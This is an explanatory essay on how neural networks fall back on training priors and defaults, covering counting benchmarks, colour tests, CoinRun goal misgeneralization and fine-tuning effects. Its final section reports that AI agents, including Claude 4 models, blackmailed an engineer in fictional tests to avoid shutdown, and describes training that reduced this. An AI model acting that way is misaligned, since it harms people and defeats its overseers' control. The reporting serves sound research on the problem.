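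Suppose a model has to count the legs of a dog in a picture that someone has altered to show five. In its training data, 95% of dogs had four legs and 5% had five, so the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of four. The picture points the other way. The features that the model extracts from it are five times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplication:

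odds of four against five = (19/1) × (1/5) = 3.8.

Odds of 3.8 to 1 in favour of four legs correspond to a probability of 3.8/4.8, or 79%. A model that always gives its most probable answer will answer "four" every time it receives evidence of this strength, even though the evidence favours five.

The reasoning is sound. If one dog in 20 really had five legs, "four" would be the right answer in 79% of cases with this evidence. Answering "four" becomes a bad policy when the proportion changes, for instance in a test where half the dogs have five legs. Given the same evidence, the probability of five legs would then be 83%.

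In this example, the evidence must be stronger than 19 to 1 to overturn the prior. A second, independent clue of 5 to 1 would be enough, since the two together would favour five legs by 25 to 1 and reduce the probability of four legs to 43%. But the real share of five-legged dogs is far below 5%. If the prior odds were 10,000 to 1 in favour of four legs, a single clue of 5 to 1 would still leave the probability of four legs at 99.95%.

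A network with the lowest possible average loss would do something like this calculation, because the usual classification loss is smallest when the output probabilities match the true probabilities given the picture. Real networks only approximate this. The calculation also can't explain a default that is stronger than the data justify, such as the share of "oak" among named trees. Decoding and the later stages of training are more likely causes of that excess.

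If the evidence disappears altogether, Bayes' rule leaves only the prior. Kang and colleagues propose that something similar happens inside networks when inputs are very unlike the training data. They define the optimal constant solution as the best output for a network that cannot see its input:

*f*\* = argmin over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ ℒ(*f*, *y*ᵢ).

This is the training formula from above, except that a single fixed output *f* replaces the network's response to each picture. The best *f* depends on the loss. For a classifier, it is the share of each label in the training data, so a network trained on 95% kettles and 5% jugs would give those two percentages for every picture. For a network trained to predict a number with squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

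The researchers hypothesise that networks' outputs move towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data. To measure how much the test inputs differed from the training inputs, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart and recorded how confidently it recognised the test inputs. A score of 0.5 means it could not tell them apart, and 1 means it always could. They then measured how far the networks' outputs were from the constant.

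Across eight datasets, the outputs tended to get closer to the constant as this score rose. The tests included blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects, skin photographs from another country and product reviews by new customers. The pattern held for three kinds of loss and for both image and text networks. It also appeared with a change of pose, when a network trained on upright handwritten digits classified a 6 that researchers rotated further and further.

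The researchers kept only the product reviews that the network had misclassified, to increase the difference from the training data. Networks are often less certain when they are wrong, so this choice alone could have brought the outputs closer to the constant. The other seven datasets do not have this problem.

Kang and colleagues explain the effect by what happens from layer to layer. A typical layer takes the features φ from the layer before and computes

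*W*φ + *b*,

where *W* is a table of learned weights and *b* is a list of learned constants called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of features, the ones that training pictures tend to produce. An unfamiliar picture produces other combinations, so *W*φ is small. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further. By the end, the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every picture.

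When the researchers set the features to zero near the end of a trained network, the remaining output was close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved a version of the argument for simplified networks, in which the final bias depends only on the training examples that are hardest for the network to classify. The bias therefore matches the constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

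The effect has exceptions, because an input can be very unlike the training data and still trigger strong features. On adversarial digits, which are images with slight changes calculated to fool a network, the outputs moved away from the constant and the features grew instead of shrinking. The same happened when the researchers added speckled noise to photographs of faces and had a network estimate the people's ages. The estimates rose, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

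Unusual poses also sometimes seem to produce outputs that do not revert to a constant. In tests by Alcorn and colleagues, a network labeled strangely posed objects with high confidence, and the labels varied widely. Reversion to a constant would have produced similar, low-confidence outputs, particularly since ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of pictures in each category.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that as the input moves away from the training data, some networks' outputs keep rising or falling in a straight line instead of settling on a constant. Settling on a constant is more likely when the input has many dimensions, when the network includes steps that limit the size of its features, and when its outputs are probabilities, which are bounded. The paper calls the constant a "data-derived default" and considers it in some ways more dangerous than a runaway output because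 it looks plausible.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that one newer type of model can revert completely to a single answer. These models read a set of labelled rows from a table of data, such as patients' records, and then make predictions for new rows. Under an assumption about how far the new rows are from the labelled ones, the model makes the same prediction for every such row, so it is exactly as accurate as a fixed guess.

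The constant a network reverts to depends on the loss as well as the data, so designers can choose it to some extent. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each answer, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for naming any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that reverts to the averages will decline. The network did decline more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures almost never declined, because declining was never the right label in its training.

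Reversion to a constant is different from answering "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has. The optimal constant solution ignores the input entirely, while a model that answers "four" has at least recognised a dog and would presumably answer "six" for an insect. Kang's results show how a network can lose the evidence and keep a prior. For the default to depend on the object, the network must lose evidence about one feature, such as the number of legs, while keeping the rest. Kang and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

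### What would tell the theories apart

Suppose a network often fails on kettles lying on their side. The theories differ on which change would help the network and what its wrong answers should look like.

| Explanation | What should help most | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal shares | Showing the same sideways photographs more often | No particular pattern |
| Local generalisation | New photographs at or near the missing angles | Objects whose training pictures look most similar |
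| Missing information | A second view of the kettle when the network is used | Objects that look the same from that side |
| Usual answer | Changing how common each answer is in training | The commonest answer, even when pictures differ |

Only the local generalisation theory predicts that a network will fail on upright objects if training omits the upright view, as Perin and Deny found with digits. Only the missing information theory predicts that the gap will remain even with unlimited, perfectly even data. Only the unequal shares theory predicts that a larger network could remove the gap on the training pictures without any change to the data. Changing only the loss, as with the points for declining to answer, should change the default output without making the network any better at reading pictures.

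In practice, these tests are harder to interpret because the causes interact. A second photograph of the kettle adds information, but it also adds evidence against the usual answer, and it may show a common view. Changing how common each answer is will usually also change which views are common.

The two boxes with identical backs show how a prior and a lack of information combine. If one box is 19 times as common as the other, the best guess from the back is always the common box, which is right 95% of the time overall but never for the rare one. Balancing the training data removes this default, so the network will be right about half the time for each box, but the back view still gives no information about which box it is.

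## Tests in which the usual answer is wrong

A program that counts the legs of an ordinary dog will answer "four", and so will one that only recognises the dog. Their answers differ once someone adds a fifth leg to the picture. As with the upside-down kettles, wrong answers scattered over several numbers suggest trouble with counting, while repeated answers of "four" suggest that the program is defaulting to the usual number.

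### Three-legged birds and four-striped shoes

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on pictures of well-known things with one element changed, using neutral questions such as how many legs an animal has. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17% accuracy and gave the usual answer 76% of the time.

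| Subject | Typical change | Correct answers |
|---|---|---:|
| Animals | A third leg on a bird | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column too many | 2.3% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe too few | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing at the start of a game | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 50.9% |

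The illusions raise the average because they are yes-or-no questions and half the pictures show the illusion in its original form. Without them, the average is 11%. The models were right on 24% of the altered illusions.

The researchers invented the grids, so the models had no facts about them to recall. Each cell held a number of dots or strokes that depended on its position, except for one odd cell. When the models miscounted the odd cell, 56% of their answers were the number that fit the pattern. A model's default answer can therefore come from an expectation it forms from the rest of the picture, without a memorised fact.

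Some of these pictures are hard for people too. A Go board normally has 19 lines each way, and few people would notice at a glance that one was missing. People under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark.

The backgrounds contributed a lot to the errors. When Vo and colleagues removed them, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. Removing the background also made some subjects, such as flags, harder to recognise, which may be why it helped. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points.

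### The same test with small numbers

*CounterCount* leaves out most pictures that people find hard. The two pictures in each of its 554 pairs differ in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears, and the counts are mostly small. The majority vote of 25 people per picture was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, though a majority vote hides individual mistakes.

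The pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the 16 models' drop from 91.6% to 49.5%. The models chose from four answers, so if their mistakes had been random, about a third would have been the usual count. The actual share was 77%, and it was still about 74% when the models had to write the number themselves.

A high score on normal pictures did not predict a high score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, while Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model, scored 64.6%. Within most families of open models, the larger versions did better. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions did worse in the two families they compared, so using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem.

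The models wrongly gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of pictures with a part removed, such as a dog with three legs, but for only 22 to 36% of pictures with a part added. This fits the idea that a prior determines the answer when the visual evidence is weak, since the gap left by a missing leg is weaker evidence than a visible extra tail.

The researchers tried four ways of getting the models to rely more on the picture:

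| Change | Models tested | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Strengthening attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of a model's input affects the next step. The researchers kept the best of 12 settings for each model, so the gain they report from strengthening attention is an upper limit. They tested reasoning only on open models, so the scores for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were measured with reasoning switched off. Vo and colleagues found that on some of their questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer, then fell. Models may reason longer about harder pictures, so the fall does not show that extra reasoning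 lowers accuracy.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. The models evidently recognise the parrot from the picture, and that is enough to make them answer with the usual number of legs.

### Which subjects do worst

In *CounterCount*, the models gave the correct count for 20% of altered insects and other bugs and 82% of altered houses. They gave the usual count for 73% of the bugs and 9% of the houses. Houses vary far more in their number of windows and doors than insects do in their number of legs, so a weaker prior for houses may explain the difference.

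*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in five areas with its benchmark, PriVE-Bench: whether an expected part is present, how many parts there are, the layout of fashion logos, the look of common objects, and brain scans. In the altered brain scans, the tumour is as bright as it would be in one type of scan, while the tissue around it appears as it would in another.

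Counting was the worst area, where the usual answer made up 77.9% of all answers across eight models, followed by fashion at 68.4%. The prompts deliberately mentioned the usual fact before asking about the picture, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The models also scored only 61 to 84% on the unaltered pictures, so some of the questions were hard even without the alteration. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% on unaltered pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, where it gave the usual answer 51.3% of the time.

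Showing the normal and altered pictures side by side raised accuracy for seven of the eight models, by up to 11 points. Close-ups helped only some of them, so difficulty seeing detail does not fully explain the errors. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points from an enlarged view of the relevant part, and GPT-5 gained 4.5 from a cropped one. For the six open models, the better of the two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points.

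### A blue strawberry

When asked about an object's colour, models often answer with the colour in the picture rather than the usual one. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five small models 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. For each picture, they asked what colour the object is here and what colour such an object usually is.

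The models identified the colour shown in the picture nearly as well for recoloured objects as for normal ones, with accuracy dropping by at most 7.3 points. When asked for an object's usual colour, they were 92 to 96% accurate with a normal picture but only 18 to 56% accurate with a recoloured one. Accuracy fell because they often reported the colour they saw, which is the opposite of favouring the usual answer.

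To find out how the models settle the conflict, the researchers intervened on their internal calculations. They ran a model twice on the same blue strawberry, once with each question, and saved the output of every component at the point where the model was about to answer. They then transplanted one component's output from one run into the other and checked how far the answer moved. If Δ is the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the visible one, then the effect of a transplant is

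*R* = (Δ after the transplant − Δ of the receiving run) / (Δ of the donor run − Δ of the receiving run).

Suppose the model scores red 2 points above blue when asked about strawberries in general, and 4 points below blue when asked about this one, so Δ is 2 in the first run and −4 in the second. If transplanting one component from the second run into the first moves Δ from 2 to −1, then *R* = (−1 − 2) / (−4 − 2) = 0.5, which means that component alone accounts for half the difference between the two answers.

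Most components made almost no difference. The exceptions included 8 to 24 attention heads per model, small units that move information from one part of the input to another. Most of these heads were in the second half of the network. Some redirected the flow of information, and a few of the last ones wrote the colour word itself.

The researchers then set the outputs of these heads to zero. This changed 68 to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. Because these heads are needed to answer with the remembered colour but not with the visible one, Lietzow and colleagues call vision the default and prior knowledge an override.

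The heads might instead carry the instruction in the word "usually", in which case switching them off would remove the information about which question the model had to answer. The researchers acknowledge that using two different questions may account for part of the asymmetry. As a check, they picked out heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed. Switching those heads off changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour. That is more than in the main experiment, but well below the 68 to 96% of answers about the usual colour that changed in that experiment. They also repeated the main experiment on stranger scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, with only 17 to 33 usable pictures per model. The asymmetry was in the same direction in all five models and statistically significant in four.

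### Why colour and counting differ

These results seem to contradict the counting tests, in which models give the remembered number even though the question is about the picture. But the colour study could not have found the errors that dominate *CounterCount*, because Lietzow and colleagues analysed only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. This excluded every case in which a model was asked about the visible colour and gave the usual one.

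Altering the colour lowered scores by a few points when the question was about the picture, while altering a count lowered scores by 42 points. The wording of the question is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since telling models to count only what they see raised scores by just 4.3 points in *CounterCount*. The models also differed, but those tested on colour were small and mostly older, which should have made them worse.

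The strength of the evidence is a more likely reason. Blue covers the whole strawberry, while a fifth leg takes up a small part of the picture and has to be told apart from the other four. In terms of the earlier five-legged dog calculation, the same prior odds would then outweigh the evidence for the leg but not the evidence for the colour. If so, the outcome depends on how clearly the model registers the feature, and neither vision nor prior knowledge is the general default.

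The picture encoders may capture the leg count well enough. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, and it distinguished the leg counts 95% of the time. As with the rotation probes, though, the classifier's task was easier than the language model's.

### Solved examples in the prompt

A user can also put solved examples before the question to show a model what to do. Vo and colleagues tried this with pictures of altered animals and found that it did not help. Some models replied that the examples looked wrong.

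In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this earlier attempt used too few examples and that the answers to those examples varied too little. They gave models up to 32 examples, made each possible answer about equally common, and used equal numbers of normal and altered pictures where they could. The table shows how much the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, changed with 16 examples compared with none.

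| Task | Altered pictures | Normal pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of an animal's legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +12.3 | +2.9 |

Across all five tasks, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on the normal ones. If the model had only learned from the examples how to format its answers, both should have risen by similar amounts. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures, and smaller versions gained less.

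The direction task is the closest of the five to the question of canonical poses. Its source collection had no pictures of objects facing up or down, so the researchers made some by editing. Without examples, the 32-billion version correctly identified the direction of 93.3% of objects facing the four ordinary directions and 45.9% of those facing up or down. When the researchers replaced the picture with a caption such as "A girl carrying an umbrella", it got 42.1% of the ordinary directions right and 2.7% of the unusual ones, compared with 16.7% expected from chance. The model evidently favors ordinary directions even without a picture. However, "up" and "down" were the right answers only for edited pictures, so the test cannot separate trouble with rare poses from a bias against using those two words.

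A handful of examples could hardly teach a model to count legs, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger models could already do it and that the prior was interfering. Two further results support this conclusion. With examples, the models paid more attention to the parts of the picture showing the legs and less to the parts identifying the animal. When the researchers blocked the identifying parts without giving any examples, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of other parts at random helped less.

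Examples did not fix an ability that was already weak. They helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. On plain pictures of 8 to 16 shapes, where no animal could mislead the model, they improved its answers for some numbers of shapes and worsened them for others.

The examples may also have worked by signalling that odd animals are common in this test. Half of them showed altered pictures, and that alone should make the model more likely to report a third leg. The loss of six points on normal animals fits this explanation, because a model that is more likely to report oddities will sometimes report one that is not there. The effect of blocking parts of the picture does not fit it, because blocking gave the model no information about how common oddities were, so both explanations are probably right.

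### Drawing something unusual

Image generators have to produce unusual images, which may be harder than recognising them. Users have complained that the generators draw clocks showing ten past ten, as in watch advertisements, whatever time they ask for, and draw wine glasses half full when they ask for one filled to the brim. When Vo and colleagues were making their test pictures, they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four.

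Wang and colleagues counted how often a model failed, which anecdotes like these cannot show. They asked Google's Gemini to edit ordinary pictures, for instance to give a bird three legs or turn a raven pink. Two people who did not know the requested edit then answered the test question for each picture. A picture counted as usable only if both gave the intended answer and found no serious flaw.

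| Requested change | Pictures made | Usable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 38.5% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 36.4% |

The generator could easily change a colour but had trouble changing a count, and the models that answer questions about pictures showed a similar pattern. Captions could be part of the reason. Kamath and colleagues found that captions seldom mention counts and hardly ever mention the relative positions of objects, so a generator that learns from captions gets little training in following such requests.

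The rates do not show how often the generator produced the usual picture instead of the requested one, because the rejects include legs with unclear outlines and objects facing halfway between two directions, as well as birds that still had two legs. The rates also cover only altered pictures, so we cannot tell how many ordinary ones would have failed the same checks. Even in the worst category, more than a third of the pictures were usable, so the generator can often follow an unusual request.

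### The Monty Hall problem with a golden sheep

In text, a well-known puzzle can serve the same purpose as a familiar animal in an image. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight models on probability problems, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems that invite a wrong intuition. The second set may simply be harder, so it is more useful to compare famous puzzles with disguised versions that have the same mathematics. Nearly all the models solved the famous versions almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox. On the disguised versions, performance fell by more than 20% on average.

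This is an advantage for the canonical wording, and the true effect may be larger, because some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise. But disguising a story usually makes it longer and stranger, which could itself cause errors.

One altered puzzle had a different answer from the original, so it could also reveal a default. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for the car. The host, who knows what is behind each door, opens another door to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the altered version, two sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants the golden one, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep and reveals the ordinary one.

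The contestant should now stay, as we can see by taking the three possible first picks in turn:

1. If the contestant picked the golden sheep, the only sheep left is the ordinary one, so the host is certain to show it.
2. If the contestant picked the car, the host chooses between two sheep and shows the ordinary one half the time.
3. If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host cannot show it.

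Each pick had a probability of one third, so the chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Several models still answered that the contestant should switch. They would have done better without knowing the original, at least if they could work through the steps above. But this is a single question, and people who know the classic answer might well make the same mistake.

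### Old answers to new problems

If models had simply memorised pairs of problems and answers, they should sometimes give the old answer when the question changes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *REVERSEMATH* by reversing problems. For example, if the original question is how many eggs there are in 3 boxes of 12, the reversed question is how many eggs are in each box if 36 eggs fill 3 equal boxes. The right answer changes from 36 to 12, so a model that answers "36" has given the old answer. A language model rewrote each problem in natural wording, and a second step checked that it had exactly one answer.

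The 20 open models tested rarely gave the old answer to reversed problems. It made up 1.4% of outputs on reversed problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and 2.9% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. The rate was only 0.4% on problems from a 2025 competition and 0.2% on a set from 2026. Zhao and colleagues point out that the older sets had more time to get into training data, which would fit memorisation, but they call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

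Even these low rates could have other causes. The reversed problem states the old answer as one of its facts, so a model might copy it without remembering anything. Some matches will also be coincidences, which are more likely when answers are small whole numbers, as they often are in school problems. The rate rose to 5.7% in a cruder version of the test that kept the original question and added a new one after it, but a model that gives the old answer there may just be answering the original question.

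Reversing the problems did not always make them harder either. Qwen3-32B scored 84.1% on the original GSM8K problems and 84.7% on the reversed ones, but its score on the 2026 set, which mixes mathematics with common sense, fell from 74.9% to 61.9%. Gemma3-27B's score on the 2025 competition rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. Some models had the same average on both versions but solved different problems in each. Familiar problems therefore give an advantage in some cases, but there is little sign here that models strongly favour the remembered answer.

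### Instructions that go against training

Developers train assistants on examples of good answers, which tend to be correct, tidy and well laid out. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can depart from this pattern when a user asks. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, include requests for wrong answers, flawed text, and advice without lists or paragraph breaks. The table gives English scores for some of the models, all from 2025.

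| Model | All eight types | Wrong on purpose | Unusual format | Code without comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3, high reasoning | 75.7 | 78.9 | 68.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 30.8 | 44.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54.2 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40.3 | 21.9 | 21.7 | 85.4 |

o3 had the best overall score. The two Qwen models differ most on wrong answers and unusual formats, where the reasoning version did far better. Reasoning may give a model a chance to notice that its first draft breaks the instruction, although the two versions also had different training. It made no such difference for code without comments, which nearly all the models could write. A convention from training is therefore not equally hard to break in every case.

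The *Inverse IFEval* scores measure how well a model followed the instructions, but not whether it did the conventional thing when it failed. The test also doesn't pair each question with an ordinary version, as *CounterCount* does with each picture, so some requests may be hard for reasons unrelated to training. And a model that won't give a wrong answer when asked may be following its honesty training, which its developers might not want users to override so easily.

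### Memory, mistakes and sensible guesses

Memorisation explains some of these errors. Fascendini and colleagues found that the models that recited riddles best also most often got altered versions wrong, and the golden sheep seems similar. But memorisation can't explain the errors on Vo's invented grids, and *REVERSEMATH* suggests that models seldom repeat a specific old answer when the question has clearly changed. Most of the errors in pictures probably come from general knowledge, such as how many legs birds have, rather than from memory of a particular picture.

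More charitably, the models may be making a sensible guess about what the user means. People mistype riddles, and someone who gets a famous one slightly wrong may well want the famous answer. Nearly all photographs that seem to show a three-legged bird show one with a leg hidden or a stick behind it, so "two" is a good guess at how many legs the bird really has.

That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because telling the models that some pictures had been altered did not solve most of the problem. In *CounterCount*, the warning also told them to count only what they saw, but their average accuracy still reached only 53.8%. People scored almost the same with and without the warning. The golden sheep is also hard to read as a typing error, since several sentences in the puzzle explain why the contestant wants it.

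The two readings can mix, as one of the reversed mathematics problems shows. The model correctly calculated the answer, −1, then wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, which is a reasonable objection to the question. But it then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20, and 20 was the answer to the original problem.

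## Whether learned behaviour shows the same pattern

Developers train language models to have behavioural dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, such as a style, a character trait or a goal. They may reward a model for admitting doubt or keeping a friendly tone, and hope that it will do the same in situations its training did not cover. If dispositions resemble object recognition, they should be strongest in the kinds of situation that were common in training.

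### Predictions from the vision evidence

The experiments with pictures suggest three predictions about trained behaviour:

1. A behaviour should weaken outside the format in which the model learned it, just as networks recognise a kettle less well from angles they have rarely seen.
2. Variety in one respect should do little for another. Siddiqui's networks saw thousands of paper clips turning about one axis and still failed when a clip turned about a new one. Chats about a thousand subjects might likewise not teach a model how to behave when it is running programs on its own.
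3. Unfamiliar input should bring out a default output, perhaps including the conventions of a good answer that some models in *Inverse IFEval* had trouble dropping.

The fading of a learned behaviour and the return to a default can have opposite effects. Suppose a developer trains a model to be sarcastic in chat and then has it manage someone's calendar. The model should be less sarcastic in the new task if the behaviour fades outside chat. But if the training made sarcasm the model's default, an unfamiliar task should bring it out, even where it doesn't fit.

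Language models learn in two main stages, so we need to know which stage supplies the default that a model returns to in an unfamiliar situation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text by many writers, so it might fall back on the way a typical text would continue. In post-training, developers use selected examples and rewards to turn the model into an assistant, so it might instead fall back on what the assistant usually did during that stage.

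### Characters that fade in emails

*Open Character Training* (2025) describes a way of giving a model a character. The researchers wrote descriptions of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one and a loving one. For each character, they trained three small open models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, first to prefer responses in character and then on text in which the model reflected on itself.

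To check the results, the researchers trained a separate classifier to identify the character behind a chat response. It scored between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on the model, on a measure that accounts for both missed and false identifications. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.09.

In 2026, other researchers repeated the test with ten of the characters and got scores of 0.86 to 0.94. They then ran the same models as agents, giving each one long instructions, a list of tools and a request, and letting it work in several steps until it sent an email. When the classifier read only the body of the email, its score fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

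The characters still showed in the emails. The classifier did about as well as guessing on emails from models with no character training, and scored 0.18 to 0.26 on emails from models that had completed only the first stage. Training in chat therefore affected behaviour outside chat, but much less than within it. The drop also varied a lot between characters.

The classifier was trained on chat responses, so it might have missed sarcasm that a person would notice in an email. To check this, the researchers removed the agent instructions and tools and asked the models just to draft the email. Most of the drop in detected sarcasm came from the agent setting, and a smaller part came from the email format. The classifier read emails in both conditions, so its lack of training on emails cannot explain the larger part. This is fairly good evidence that a behaviour weakens outside the format in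 which a model learned it, although only for small models and one kind of task.

### The coin at the end of the level

The video game CoinRun gives a cleaner test of which kind of variety helps. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. Only the coin earned a reward. A program generated the levels, so they varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

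The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers let it pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training.

A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the small difference.

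Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing it in more reduced them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level. Agents trained this way went to the coin wherever it was, even far outside that range.

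Such a small share may be enough because going to the coin earns the reward in every level, while running right fails in some of the altered ones. Learning to go to the coin therefore improves results on some levels without worsening them on others, unlike in the earlier kettle example, where improving on one view made the network worse on another. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. Agents still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large.

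These results support the prediction that one kind of variety does not replace another. Thousands of different layouts taught the agent to handle new layouts, but only variety in the coin's position taught it to seek the coin. A developer who wants a model to be honest might similarly need to train it on conversations where the honest answer differs from the one that pleases the user, since more conversations where the two answers match would not help to separate honesty from pleasing the user.

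When two rules earn equal reward in training, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training favoured neither colour nor shape, so the preference for colour presumably came from the network's design or the way it learns.

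### Fallback answers from fine-tuning

An image network trained from scratch tends towards the optimal constant solution as its input becomes less familiar. A language model has already been through pretraining when developers fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a smaller set of examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that such a model learns a good "blind guess" for the fine-tuning questions it cannot answer, and then uses the same guess for other questions it cannot answer. In symbols, the guess is

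*P*ᵤₙ𝒻 = argmin over *P* of Σ ℒ(*P*, *s*ᵢ),

where *P* is a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers, *s*ᵢ is the target answer or reward for example *i*, and ℒ is the loss. The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples, because the model can use its existing knowledge for the others.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. In one version, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. In both versions, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly.

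As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. The second model's default came from a minority of its training examples, the ones that were hard for it.

A test with trivia questions showed that it matters more which examples are labelled "I don't know" than how many are. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often the less familiar a question was. When they assigned the same number of these labels regardless of familiarity, the model gave the reply about equally often for all questions.

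Rewards can also set the default, as they did for the image network that learned to decline when it lost points for wrong labels. Here, the model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, it guessed if it also lost 3 points for declining, but declined if there was no penalty for doing so.

Developers can therefore choose what a model falls back on, at least for short factual answers. A disposition such as caution might work the same way, with the model falling back on the behaviour it was trained to show in the hardest cases, but these experiments did not test that.

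### When pretraining shows through

The unfamiliar questions in those tests looked just like the fine-tuning questions, except that the model didn't know the facts they asked about. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the whole situation was unlike post-training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had tested models from several developers as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some of them, including the Claude 4 models, did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behaviour had consisted of chats without tools.

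Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had left a gap. They think the gap was largely responsible, partly because behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. In their account, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as it predicts an AI in such a story would, based on the science fiction in its pretraining data. This account fits the finding that the model behaved significantly worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still behaved badly quite often when the AI was called Claude.

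If expectations from pretraining cause the bad behaviour, changing those expectations should reduce it. The researchers trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, which were not aimed at blackmail or the other test situations, and the bad behaviour fell significantly. With a larger set that also included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the stories might also have taught good behaviour more directly.

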